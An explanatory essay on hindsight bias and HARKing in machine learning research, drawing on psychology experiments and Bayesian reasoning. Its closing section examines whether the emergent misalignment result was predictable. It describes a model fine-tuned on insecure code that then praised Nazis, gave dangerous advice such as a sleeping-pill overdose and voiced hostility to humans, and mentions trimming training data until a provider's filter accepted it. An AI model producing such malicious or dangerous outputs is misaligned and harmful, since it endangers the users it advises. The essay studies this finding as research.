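# Hindsight rationalization of surprising machine learning results and how to guard against it

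## What is hindsight rationalization, and how does it differ from explaining a result?

Hindsight rationalization is coming up with an explanation after seeing a result and presenting it as if it had made the result predictable, when it had not. It draws on hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable after learning it than it was beforehand. Psychologists have found this bias in settings as varied as elections, medical diagnosis and court cases, and Roese and Vohs (2012) report in *Hindsight Bias* that more than 800 scholarly papers deal with it.

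Hindsight rationalization in machine learning typically follows an experiment with an unexpected outcome. Researchers and onlookers say that anyone could have predicted it, and they give a reason. They are sometimes right, but the claim sounds the same when they are wrong, and researchers who accept it too easily will overestimate how well they understand the systems they build.

### One result, two explanations

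Suppose a team tests a language model on a set of arithmetic word problems, and it solves 60% of them. The team then fine-tunes the model on several thousand pages of commercial contracts and tests it on the same problems again. This time it solves 67%.

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs fit a large body of examples. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, specific dataset, such as the contracts in that story. A benchmark, such as the word problems, is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, used to compare two models or the same model at two different times.

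Suppose a model scores higher on word problems after training on contracts. A hindsight rationalization might be that contracts are full of conditions, exceptions and defined terms, so training on them makes the model better at tracking which quantity belongs to which party, which is most of what a word problem requires. This explanation makes the higher score seem obvious once the result is known.

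Now suppose the score had dropped to 53%. The drop would have seemed unsurprising, because contracts contain hardly any arithmetic. Fine-tuning on narrow material also overwrites some of what the model learned earlier, and it pulls the model toward the long, hedged sentences of lawyers when a word problem needs a short chain of sums.

Both explanations are plausible, since practice on one task sometimes helps with another and further training sometimes erodes older skills. Most people would probably accept whichever explanation they heard, and they hear only one because only one result occurs. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates this problem with Friedrich Spee, a priest who wrote about witch trials in 1631. A wicked life was treated as proof of the accused woman's guilt, but so was a good life, since witches were said to feign virtue. Both fear and calm in prison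 also counted against her. Spee heard the confessions of many condemned women, so he could see that opposite evidence led to the same verdict. A spectator at a single trial would have heard only one version of the argument and might have found it reasonable.

To learn whether the contracts taught the model to track conditions, the team would need a control experiment, which changes or removes one factor to test whether that factor causes the result. The team could fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the same number of pages of writing about cooking. If that copy also reaches 67%, the contracts' conditions and defined terms probably contributed little to the result.

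### Four activities that look alike

An "of course" after a result can express at least four different things, and people often run them together.

One form of hindsight bias is misremembering one's own forecast. A researcher might tell a colleague on Monday that the score will probably fall, see it rise, and then recall having expected a rise. A note written on Monday would expose this factual error. Roese and Vohs call it memory distortion and place it at the lowest of three levels of hindsight bias, below the belief that the outcome had to happen and, at the top, the belief that one could personally have foreseen it. *How many hindsight biases are there?* (Blank, Nestler and colleagues, 2008) had drawn much the same three-way division and argued that the parts are partially independent. On that view, a person can remember a forecast correctly and still feel that the outcome was bound to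 happen.

Judging that other people should have foreseen the result is a different matter. Roese and Vohs give the example of a patient who sues a doctor for missing a tumour on an early X-ray. A second doctor, who has seen a later X-ray that clearly shows the tumour, testifies that the first should have spotted it. Such a judgment is wrong when it relies on information the other person did not have, but it can also be fair. If several published experiments had already shown arithmetic scores rising after training on legal text, a critic could reasonably say that the team should have expected 67%. The critic has to support that judgment with evidence that was available before the experiment.

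A post-hoc explanation is one constructed after the result it explains. It may be true or false, and constructing one is not an error, since scientists have to make sense of results they did not expect. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, distinguish exploratory research, which looks through data for new hypotheses, from confirmatory research, which tests hypotheses fixed in advance, usually on new data. They regard both as essential. For Roese and Vohs, the difference between learning from experience and hindsight bias is whether people apply new knowledge to present and future decisions, where it is useful, or to what somebody could have known in the past, where it misleads. The team may therefore treat its explanation as a reason to try tax law next, but not as a reason to think that 67% was predictable.

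The last of the four is HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, defined it as presenting a post-hoc hypothesis in a research report as though it had come first. The team would be HARKing if it wrote "we hypothesized that training on contracts would improve arithmetic reasoning" when it had made no such hypothesis before seeing the results. A post on *The Costs of HARKing* compares the practice to a Texan who fires at a barn wall, paints targets around the bullet holes and shows them off as proof of his aim. Such a report is misleading because readers assume the hypothesis survived a test that could have refuted it, when no such test took place. Lange and colleagues point out that hindsight bias can produce HARKing unintentionally, as when a researcher sincerely misremembers what the team expected.

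Researchers dispute how much damage HARKing does. Kerr suspected that its harms exceed its benefits but conceded that the question was complex and needed research. Rubin, in *The Costs of HARKing*, rejected all twelve potential harms on Kerr's list, arguing variously that they are misconceived, have other causes, lack evidence, or overlook peer review and public access to data. Even so, Rubin holds that constructing a hypothesis from the results and presenting it as a prior one is never acceptable, while retrieving a hypothesis word for word from the published literature after seeing the results always is. This defence of retrieval has some merit, because nobody could have shaped an already published hypothesis to fit a later experiment. It is weaker where the literature contains opposing hypotheses, such as "practice transfers" and "fine-tuning erodes", since an author can then retrieve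 whichever one the data favoured.

Hindsight rationalization combines an explanation of a result, which is harmless and may be true, with the mistaken claim that the explanation would have led people to expect the result. In HARKing, researchers claim that they predicted the result, whereas a commentator rationalizing in hindsight more often claims that anyone could have. Explaining a result tends to encourage the mistaken claim. According to Roese and Vohs, the better the story, the greater the hindsight bias, and a surprising outcome heightens the bias only if people find an explanation that resolves the surprise.

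### What a result can do for a hypothesis

Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes it possible to put numbers on all this. The convenient form uses odds, here the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of a rival. For a hypothesis H, a rival R and an observed result E:

posterior odds of H against R = prior odds of H against R × P(E | H) / P(E | R)

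P(E | H) is the probability of the result if H is true. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) treats as a measure of how much better H predicts the data than R does. The result enters the calculation only through this ratio, so how satisfying the explanation feels makes no difference.

Hypothesis H is that contracts teach the model to track conditions, and hypothesis R is that unrelated fine-tuning wears down old skills. Ignoring ties, assume that the score has a 0.8 probability of rising and a 0.2 probability of falling if H is true, but only a 0.2 probability of rising if R is true. If the score rises, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2, so the odds of H against R quadruple. Someone who considers only these two hypotheses and starts at even odds moves to four to one, or an 80% probability of H. A sceptic who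 starts at one to nine moves to four to nine, or about 31%. They still disagree, but both have multiplied their odds by the same number. If the score falls instead, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.8, and the odds of H drop to a quarter of what they were.

Compare a third account: "fine-tuning reorganizes a model's abilities in complicated ways." It fits a rise and a fall equally well. Since the two probabilities must add up to one, it gives each of them 0.5. A person with no idea at all would also say 0.5, so against that person the likelihood ratio is exactly one, and the account gains nothing whichever way the score moves. (It does beat R after a rise, by 0.5 to 0.2, but so would a coin.)

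Someone who rationalizes a result in hindsight decides how likely it was only after seeing it. If the score rises, the commentator feels that one explanation made a rise about 80% likely. If it falls, the same commentator feels that the other explanation made a fall about 80% likely. These probabilities add up to 160%, which is impossible because the score can't both rise and fall. Each of the two explanations about contracts is a reasonable hypothesis on its own, but a person ready to give either one, depending on the outcome, really held a mixture of the two, which didn't predict whether the score would rise or fall.

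The philosopher Popper (1962), in *Science*, described the same defect in the psychology of his youth. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A follower of Freud could explain the first act by repression and the second by sublimation. A follower of Alfred Adler could explain both by feelings of inferiority, which made one man need to prove that he dared commit the crime and the other that he dared attempt the rescue. Admirers were impressed that these theories always fitted, but Popper came to see this as their weakness. He contrasted them with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly displaced. If photographs taken during an eclipse had shown no displacement, the theory would have been refuted. Popper thought much of what Freud and Adler said was important,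 and he did not conclude that they were wrong, but he argued that the observations they cited could not count as support.

There is a companion rule, the one that gives Yudkowsky's essay its title. Before the result comes in, the average of the beliefs one might end up with, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must equal the belief one holds already:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

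In the contracts example, a researcher who is 90% sure of H and gives R the remaining 10% should, by the figures above, expect a rise with probability 0.74. A rise would lift confidence in H from 90% to about 97%. A fall, with probability 0.26, would cut it to about 69%. Weighted by their probabilities, the small gain and the large loss balance exactly. Anyone who says that a rise supports H must therefore accept that a fall would have counted against it. When someone calls a result obvious, it is useful to ask whether the opposite result would have counted against their explanation.

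A vague theory can still gain support from a result, but less than an exact theory that predicted it. Suppose the benchmark reports whole percentages and the result is 67%. An exact theory gave 67% a probability of 0.9. A vague theory, which held that the score would "improve somewhat", spread its 0.9 evenly over the ten scores from 61% to 70%, giving each 0.09. Both theories predicted an improvement with 90% confidence, but the result favors the exact one by a factor of ten. It also favors the vague theory over ignorance by a factor of about nine, because a person with no idea would give each of the 101 possible scores a probability of roughly 0.01.

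Anyone who sees 67% can then write down a theory that predicts exactly 67%, but the theory's low prior odds offset its better fit. Before the experiment there were ten such exact theories, one for each score from 61% to 70%, and no reason to prefer any of them. If the ten together were as credible as the vague theory, each was one-tenth as credible on its own. The tenfold gain from the result makes the 67% theory only as credible as the vague one, and it becomes more credible only if a repeat of the experiment gives 67% again.

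In Bayes' theorem, the likelihood P(E | H) is the same whether someone states H before or after the experiment. Timing matters in practice because people may judge that likelihood differently once they know the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that scientists often design experiments so that everyone can agree on the likelihoods, and any remaining disagreement is then about prior beliefs. A verbal explanation of a fine-tuning result seldom comes with an agreed likelihood, so the person giving it can choose one after seeing the result.

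Several practices remove some of that freedom by putting expectations on record. Preregistration means making a dated record of hypotheses, methods and analysis before anyone has seen the data. It also limits researcher degrees of freedom, the choices in design, analysis and reporting that a team can adjust after seeing results. For example, a team might try four benchmarks and report only the one that improved. A prediction survey asks people to forecast a study's results before seeing them. A registered forecast is a dated prediction, often with a probability, that someone scores after the experiment.

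### Why machine learning is exposed

Machine learning has this problem even though neural networks, the kind of model behind most current systems, consist entirely of mathematics and code and are in principle open to exact analysis. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the field has relatively few theories that predict reliably far outside the conditions already studied, and existing theory often cannot specify in advance when a network will generalize, meaning perform well on cases it did not meet in training. The main exception is scaling laws, which are measured regularities that hold across many orders of magnitude. They let researchers predict a large model's final loss, a measure of its error in training, before training it, but they do not predict how several thousand pages of contracts will affect its arithmetic.

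Machine learning has only partial theories. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists what each one covers and what it leaves out. Approximation theory describes which functions a network could represent, but not how training would find them. Optimization theory is often strongest for networks much wider than usual. Work on large general-purpose models still combines empirical laws with an incomplete account of mechanisms. This makes hindsight rationalization easy, because researchers have enough respectable ideas to explain almost any outcome, and few of those ideas are precise enough to have ruled out the opposite one.

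*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that a "mechanics" of learning is emerging, grounded in first-principles calculations that closely predict experimental results. For now, the paper describes growing bodies of work that point toward such a theory. If that programme succeeds, researchers will be able to calculate the likelihood of more results beforehand, and others will be able to check claims that a result was predictable.

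The speed of machine learning publishing makes the problem worse. Lange and colleagues observe that new methods in statistics and machine learning keep appearing without enough studies to evaluate and compare them. They argue that most published empirical studies of methods are essentially exploratory, even when they are presented as if they were confirmatory. Their survey covered 115 biostatistics articles, so applying the claim to machine learning is an extrapolation, though a plausible one. Machine learning papers also usually appear as preprints before peer review, and people often comment on them on social media and forums within hours. In the invented example, the cookery control would need a new dataset, another round of fine-tuning and another benchmark run. By the time those results were ready, many readers would have settled on the explanation about contracts, and nobody could tell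 what they had expected unless someone had asked them before they saw the original result.

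## What do experiments show about hindsight bias?

To measure hindsight bias, psychologists tell only one of two groups what happened, ask both how likely that outcome was, and compare the answers. Baruch Fischhoff established this method as a doctoral student at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and his *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) reports three such experiments.

### A war with four endings

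In Fischhoff's experiment, students in Israel read a description, about 150 words long, of an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the 1814 war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and included points in favour of each side. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely in mountains that suited their raids, and the older British commanders had learned to fight on the plains. The students then assigned probabilities totalling 100% to four possible outcomes.

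One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a sentence that reported a different ending as the true one. The British actually won, so three of these four groups received false information. Fischhoff could therefore see how a reported ending affects people's judgment whether or not it is true. The averages for the English-speaking students, about 20 to a group, were as follows.

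| Ending of the war | Probability from students who knew no ending | Probability from students who had read that this ending occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff repeated the procedure using accounts of a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two cases from a psychotherapist's files. Across the materials there were 24 comparisons like the four in the table, and in every one, people who had read that an outcome occurred gave it a higher probability than people who had not. The increase ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and averaged 10.8. Reading that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled the odds people gave it, and the multiplier tended to be larger for outcomes that had seemed less likely beforehand. Only 2.1%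 of those who had read of an outcome gave it a probability of 100%.

The ending students believed also affected which facts they considered relevant. They rated each of the passage's twelve facts on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Among Hebrew-speaking students, its average rating was 5.78 for those who believed the British had won, 4.11 for those who believed the Gurkhas had won, and 4.28 for those who knew no ending. The lesson learned from the reverses helps explain a British victory but is a minor detail in a Gurkha one.

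Giving an outcome a higher probability after it happens is not necessarily a mistake. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, give the example of an urn that holds red and blue balls in an unknown proportion. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two of each colour, so the best estimate of the chance of blue on the fifth draw is 50%. The fifth ball is blue, which raises the estimate for the next draw (to 57% if every proportion was equally likely at the start). A student who reads that the Gurkhas won may likewise have learned something about mountain warfare. The rise in Fischhoff's first experiment could therefore include some real learning, and nobody can calculate how much would be justified for a unique event like this war.

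Fischhoff's second experiment avoids this difficulty by asking people to ignore the outcome. Eighty students in a statistics class read passages with a reported outcome and were told to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. Even if the outcome taught them something real about mountain warfare, they were supposed to answer without using it. If they could set the outcome aside, their answers should have matched those of people who never heard it. In 13 of 16 comparisons, they gave the reported outcome a higher probability than those people had, by 9.2 points on average. The average in the first experiment, which had no instruction to ignore the outcome, was 10.8 points, and the difference was not statistically significant. For the Atlanta case, students who did not know the outcome gave the one that really occurred a probability of 11.3%, while students who knew it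 claimed they would have given it 24.6%.

The Gurkha war produced much weaker results in this second experiment, and those for two of its four endings went slightly in the wrong direction. Fischhoff saw no reason for this except chance. With fewer than 25 people in each group, some unevenness is likely.

In the third experiment, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who knew an outcome credited the others with more foresight than those who did not, in 14 of 16 comparisons and by 8.7 points on average. A reviewer who says that the whole field should have expected a result is also judging other people's foresight after learning the outcome.

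### Remembering one's own forecast

Fischhoff's students made no forecasts, so the experiments compared answers from different people. Psychologists call this the hypothetical design because participants report what they would have said. In the memory design, the same people make a forecast, learn the outcome and then try to recall their forecast.

Fischhoff and Beyth used the memory design to study predictions about President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in the first half of 1972. Before each trip, Israeli students gave probabilities for fifteen possible events, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the two superpowers agreeing on a joint space programme. The researchers did not tell them there would be a second session. Two weeks to several months after the trip, they asked the students to fill in the same questionnaire with the probabilities they had originally given,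 reconstructing any they had forgotten. The students then marked which events they believed had happened.

About three-quarters of the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events that they believed had occurred. The share was 67% when students recalled their forecasts after about two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The pattern was much weaker for events that had not occurred. Only 57% of students generally remembered giving these lower probabilities than they really had, which is not reliably different from chance, and in one class about 60% remembered giving higher ones. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people notice what happens more than what fails to happen. They also note that observers had expected the trips to achieve more than they did, so some of the non-events may have been memorable surprises.

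Ordinary forgetting does not explain the main result. People with faulty memories tend to recall extreme numbers as less extreme, so they should remember a forecast of 5% as higher and a forecast of 95% as lower. Since unlikely events mostly did not happen and likely ones mostly did, these errors would go in the opposite direction from hindsight bias. A more serious weakness is that only 53% of the students who made forecasts were in class for the second session. The researchers mailed questionnaires to the absentees who had given an address, and 23 of them replied.

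The distorted memories made the past look less surprising than it had been. In their original forecasts, the students had been too sure that certain things would not happen. By their own later account, 10% of the events to which they gave no chance did occur, as did 16% of those they put at 5%. But hardly any of the events they remembered putting below 30% had occurred. Suppose a person gave an event a 30% chance, saw it happen and remembers having said 50%. The correct lesson is that the available information left a lot of room for surprises. Fischhoff and Beyth point out that this person may instead resolve to be better prepared for events that look 50% likely, and will then be surprised again by the next one that looks 30% likely.

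Making an explicit forecast did not seem to help much either. The researchers asked students who had missed the first session to reconstruct the forecasts they would have made. More than 60% of them showed the bias, compared with about two-thirds of those who had made real forecasts. The comparison is rough, because the researchers had to judge the reconstructions against other students' forecasts, but it suggests that a forecast protects people from hindsight bias only if they reread it.

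The two designs test different levels of Roese and Vohs's scheme. Recalling one's own number tests memory distortion. Saying how probable an outcome was, given the facts, comes closer to a judgment of inevitability, and saying what one would have answered without knowing the outcome is a judgment of foreseeability. Some researchers now measure all three in the same people. *Hindsight bias in depression* asked participants to imagine everyday situations that ended well or badly. Those with more depressive symptoms judged the bad endings more inevitable and more foreseeable, and also remembered their own expectations as gloomier than they had been. They showed no such pattern for good endings. The three levels moved together in that study, but they can also diverge. For example, someone whose project has failed may find it comforting to believe that the failure was inevitable and that nobody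 could have foreseen it.

### When the outcome is a research finding

Scientists have long complained that the public finds their results obvious. Yudkowsky's *Hindsight Devalues Science*, which draws on a psychology textbook, quotes the magazine editor Cullen Murphy as saying that social scientists discover every day that people behave much as one would expect.

In a 1949 review of *The American Soldier*, a large study of United States troops in the Second World War, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld reversed several of the findings and presented them as real, each with a short comment on why it was unsurprising. He wrote that better-educated men had shown more neurotic symptoms than less educated men, as anyone who thinks of intellectuals as highly strung would expect. Men from the countryside had supposedly been in better spirits than men from cities because they were used to hardship, and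 soldiers had supposedly been keener to go home during the fighting than after Germany surrendered because nobody wants to be killed. Lazarsfeld then revealed that the researchers had found the opposite in every case, and argued that readers would have called the real findings obvious too.

This was a demonstration for readers, not an experiment, because Lazarsfeld did not record what anybody thought before he revealed the true findings. Wong (1995) later tested something similar by giving people summaries of twelve studies of teaching methods, as Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) describe in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*. Some summaries stated the true finding and others its opposite, and only some included an explanation. Participants rated the findings as more obvious when an explanation was included.

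Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises*, studied hindsight bias in how people judge scientific results. They were concerned about observers who say that a study's results were highly predictable and the study unnecessary. All participants read how certain experiments worked. The hindsight group also read what the experiments had found, while the foresight group considered the same results as possibilities. The hindsight group found the results less surprising and thought they were more likely to recur if someone repeated the experiment.

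People who knew that the result was real were more confident that it would replicate than the foresight group, whose members only supposed that it had occurred. One result gives some reason to expect the same result again, but both groups could take that into account, so they should have been equally confident if they reasoned equally well. In machine learning, the equivalent would be a team that sees a benchmark score rise after one training run and decides that it does not need a second.

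Slovic and Fischhoff also asked some participants who knew the result to explain how the experiment could have come out the other way. This reduced the bias but did not remove it. The finding has shaped most later attempts to correct the bias, and it fits the idea that people overrate a known result partly because they have stopped thinking about the alternatives.

Munnich and colleagues tested that idea in a preregistered study. They used four published studies, on topics such as early television viewing and language delay, or font style and learning. One group explained a finding without knowing it was the real one, another explained it knowing it was real, and a third received both the finding and a ready-made explanation. Everyone then explained how the opposite could have happened, rated how hard that was, and judged how surprising the real finding was and how likely it was to replicate.

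The researchers expected people who knew the finding to have more trouble with the opposite one. That did not happen reliably among either the 112 online workers or the 166 psychology students. The online workers who did not know the finding gave the highest surprise ratings for all four studies, but the differences were statistically significant for only one. The students showed no reliable differences in surprise. Ratings of replication hardly differed between the groups.

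This is weaker evidence against hindsight bias than it looks. All participants had to explain the opposite result before giving the ratings used to detect the bias, and Munnich and colleagues suspect that doing so removed the bias. The groups were also small. If the 112 online workers were split evenly, a true difference of the size typical in this field would have reached significance in less than half of comparisons between two groups on one study.

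### How large and how reliable is the effect?

Researchers who pool many experiments usually express the difference between two groups in standard deviations, a measure called *d*. If answers in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a *d* of 0.4 means that about 61% of the time, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. With no bias, the figure would be 50%.

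Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, found effects of about that size. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) reported an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it likely, equivalent to a *d* of roughly 0.35. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies and found a *d* of 0.39. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also found that the bias was larger for events that happened than for events that did not, as in the Nixon study, and smaller among people familiar with the task.

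Averages like these depend on which studies researchers chose to publish, so close repetitions of the original experiments are a useful check. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated two classic experiments with much larger samples. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports a bias of 0.60 among 890 participants in the repetition of Fischhoff's second experiment, in which participants try to ignore the outcome. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports a bias of 0.40 among 608 participants in the repetition of Slovic and Fischhoff's first experiment, which used scientific results as material.

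Other replication attempts have failed. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study of Fischhoff (1975)*, ran Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who did not. An exploratory analysis pooling all their comparisons gave a *d* of just 0.12. They conclude that the original experiment replicates poorly. FORRT also lists a failed replication by Pinto (2024). Both studies added measures of depressive symptoms to Fischhoff's experiment, and FORRT quotes Pinto's result in almost the same words that Seda and colleagues use, so both may report the same project.

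Two teams ran the same experiment and obtained 0.60 and 0.12. The larger sample and the meta-analyses make it hard to doubt that the bias exists. But its size evidently varies a good deal with the people and the circumstances, and its being well known is not a good reason to assume that it affected a particular case.

### Why surprise can strengthen the bias or remove it

Fischhoff considered several explanations. People might start from a probability of 100%, because the event did happen, and adjust downward too little. They might also reason backward from the outcome to its causes, which hides the points where events could have gone differently, much as solving a maze from the exit hides the wrong turnings. Fischhoff favoured a third explanation, that people who hear an outcome immediately fit it together with everything else they know about the case. This would explain why the relevance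 ratings changed along with the probabilities. It would also explain why people can't undo the effect when asked to, because they don't notice their picture of the earlier situation changing.

Fischhoff's *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* describes how much material people have for explaining outcomes after the fact. They can explain one failure with "haste makes waste" and another with "he who hesitates is lost", and each proverb sounds wise until someone compares them. Fischhoff also reproduces two share-price charts from a guide for investors. One shows the pattern that supposedly comes before a fall in price and the other shows the pattern for a rise, but the two are practically identical up to the final movement.

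Pezzo (2003) developed this idea into an account centered on surprise. When an outcome matches expectations, people have little to explain, so they hardly revise their view of the past and show little bias. When an outcome surprises them, they look for an explanation. If they find one, the surprise fades and the outcome seems to have been foreseeable. If they don't, they stay surprised and may take this as a sign that nobody could have known. The bias then disappears, or it reverses and people judge the outcome *less* predictable than they would have beforehand.

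On this account, a strange machine learning result could have opposite effects on two readers, even if they had the same expectations beforehand. A reader who knows of a mechanism that seems to fit would soon regard the result as obvious, while one who can't think of a mechanism would remain astonished.

Several experiments fit this account. Fischhoff found that learning an outcome multiplied its judged odds most when the outcome was unlikely, as one would expect if his students could usually explain the ending they read about. In a study by Maguire and colleagues (2011), summarized by Munnich and colleagues, readers were less surprised that people overslept on an important day if they were given a plausible reason, such as a power cut that stopped the alarm clock, than if they had to think of one themselves. How easily an explanation comes to mind also appears to matter. When Sanna and colleagues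 (2002) used the Gurkha war again, people who had to list two thoughts about a different ending judged that ending more likely, while people who had to list ten judged it less likely, presumably because they struggled to reach ten.

People can also keep believing an explanation after the evidence for it is discredited. Anderson and colleagues (1980) gave people data suggesting either that a taste for risk makes firefighters better at their job or that it makes them worse, and asked them to explain the link. Participants still believed in the link after learning that the data were invented.

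However, the sense-making account allows a surprising outcome to increase the bias, remove it or reverse it, so a psychologist could fit it to any of these results by looking only at the final judgments. A fair test has to establish separately whether people found an explanation, or control whether they receive one. Wong's experiment met this requirement, and its result favoured the account. The experiment by Munnich and colleagues also met it, but students who received an explanation reported slightly more surprise than those who did not know the finding, although the difference was not reliable.

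Some hindsight bias may be a by-product of learning. In a 2023 study by Groß, Kreis and colleagues, which *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* builds on, people estimated values for a set of objects and later recalled their estimates. Learning the true values of some objects shifted their memories of their estimates for others of the same kind. It also made them better at estimating values for new objects. Their general knowledge of the subject had improved, and they could no longer fully recall what they had thought before.

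### Does expertise protect people?

Fischhoff found that psychology students with at least a year of statistics judged the Atlanta case in much the same way as students with none. Knowing how to calculate a probability may not help people reconstruct what they thought before they knew the outcome. Knowledge of the subject seems to help more, since Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found a smaller bias among people familiar with a task.

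Professionals may be prone to hindsight bias too. Fischhoff maintained that such biases occur in people who study the past professionally as well as in laypeople, though the evidence on historians in *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* comes largely from historians' own remarks about their craft. Bradon, in *Outcome Bias in Judgements of the Quality of Experimental Designs*, asked people to rate how well other researchers had designed their experiments. Knowing how an experiment had turned out influenced the ratings more than any other factor did. This is outcome bias, judging the quality of a decision by its result, and it is closely related to hindsight bias. Under the sense-making account, experts may have an additional problem because, although they make better forecasts, they also know more mechanisms and so can explain a surprise faster.

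The participants in these experiments were mostly students, along with some online workers, so applying the results to machine learning researchers is an inference. It is reasonable to the extent that the bias also appears when people judge scientific findings, and machine learning has many half-tested mechanisms that people can use to explain findings. But researchers who run similar experiments every week may be familiar enough with the task to show less of the bias than students reading about a colonial war.

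Even at full strength, the effect that Fischhoff measured is too small to make an unexpected result look obvious. If a researcher would have given a result a 20% chance, doubling the odds raises that to 33%, so the result would still be surprising. Something else must be involved when a whole community says it knew all along. Fischhoff noted that it is flattering to believe, or to let others believe, that one would have known, and people writing in public have more reason to give that impression than anonymous students filling in a questionnaire. People who really did expect the result may also be more likely to speak up than those who were surprised.

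## Was emergent misalignment obvious, as some said after it was published?

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears in a model after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported it in February 2025. After they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, it began to praise Nazis and give dangerous advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers the team asked before publication found the results highly surprising, though some people online later said they had expected them. This suggests the result was not obvious to researchers in general, although a few people held views that made it less strange.

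### An accidental discovery

The team was originally studying whether a model can describe a behaviour it learned in fine-tuning. It had fine-tuned one model on about 6,000 short exchanges in which a user, apparently a beginner, asks for simple code and receives code with a security hole that the reply doesn't mention. The blogger thezvi, in *On Emergent Misalignment*, reprints Betley's short account of what happened next. The team asked its models whether they were aligned with human values, and this one gave itself much lower scores. The models had described their other learned behaviours fairly well, so the team checked whether this description was accurate too.

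The discovery depended on several lucky steps. OpenAI's automatic filter rejected an earlier version of the training file, and Betley had to remove suspicious-looking examples until it accepted the rest. Later tests showed that the effect is very weak with 2,000 examples, so a stricter filter might have hidden it. A colleague suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe, but the model refused to give one. The researchers then asked for its thoughts about humans and AIs, and after some attempts they got a clearly malicious answer. The final wording of that question gets a malicious answer only about 5% of the time, so they could have stopped after a few ordinary replies. The people who built the model were best placed to predict its behaviour, and they had treated the experiment as a low priority.

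When a user complained of boredom, the fine-tuned model suggested a large dose of sleeping pills without explaining the risk. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it listed leading Nazis. But it often answered the same questions normally. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up post, reports that only 6% of answers were misaligned in the most affected of the open models, a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Anyone who claims to have expected the result should therefore have expected occasional malice on many subjects, rather than a consistently malicious model.

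### The survey before publication

Before releasing the paper, the team gave researchers a long list that mixed the real results with other plausible experiments and outcomes, and asked how surprising each would be. Overall, the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans described the survey when announcing the paper, and Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* reproduced the description on February 26, 2025.

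The mixed list matters because a question can give away its answer. If the team had described only the insecure-code experiment and asked whether the model would praise Hitler, many respondents would have guessed from the question that it did. They would then have been in nearly the same position as Fischhoff's students who had already read how the war ended. A long list of plausible outcomes does not give this hint. It also lets researchers compare each person's rating of the real result with their ratings of the alternatives, which is necessary because some people call almost everything surprising.

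That comparison depends on the quality of the invented alternatives. Real results will stand out if the invented ones are tame, such as a model that writes insecure code in a second programming language. Specific outcomes are also less likely than the general ones that include them, so a researcher could have expected some bad behaviour outside coding and still have been astonished by the references to Hitler. Separate scores for each item would show whether respondents doubted the general effect or only its more shocking details, but Evans's announcement gives only the overall finding. It also omits how many people took part and how the team chose them. Respondents rated their surprise instead of stating probabilities, so nobody can score their answers as forecasts.

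Evans later called it a "little survey" in a mid-2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* gives the survey more weight, describing the respondents as experts and treating their surprise as evidence of an alarming gap in understanding. There may well be such a gap, but the survey is weak evidence for it because it was small and we don't know who took it.

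### What people said afterwards

A Twitter user, Will, wrote that broader misalignment seemed a fairly straightforward result, because the team had deliberately trained the model to undermine human interests in one area. Evans replied that researchers who did not know the results had not expected them. Will accepted this but disagreed with those researchers, which is easy to do once the result is known.

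thezvi concluded that most people who called the result expected were misrepresenting what they had previously thought, and that the survey proved it. The survey can't prove that much. It shows what a group of researchers thought, and none of the commenters need have been among them. If the announcement reached 50,000 people and one in a hundred had really expected the result, 500 people could have truthfully said so. Only a dated record could show whether a particular person was one of them. Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models, made a better argument by asking why people who found the result so obvious had never mentioned it before. Janus had seen far more claims of obviousness after results than predictions before them.

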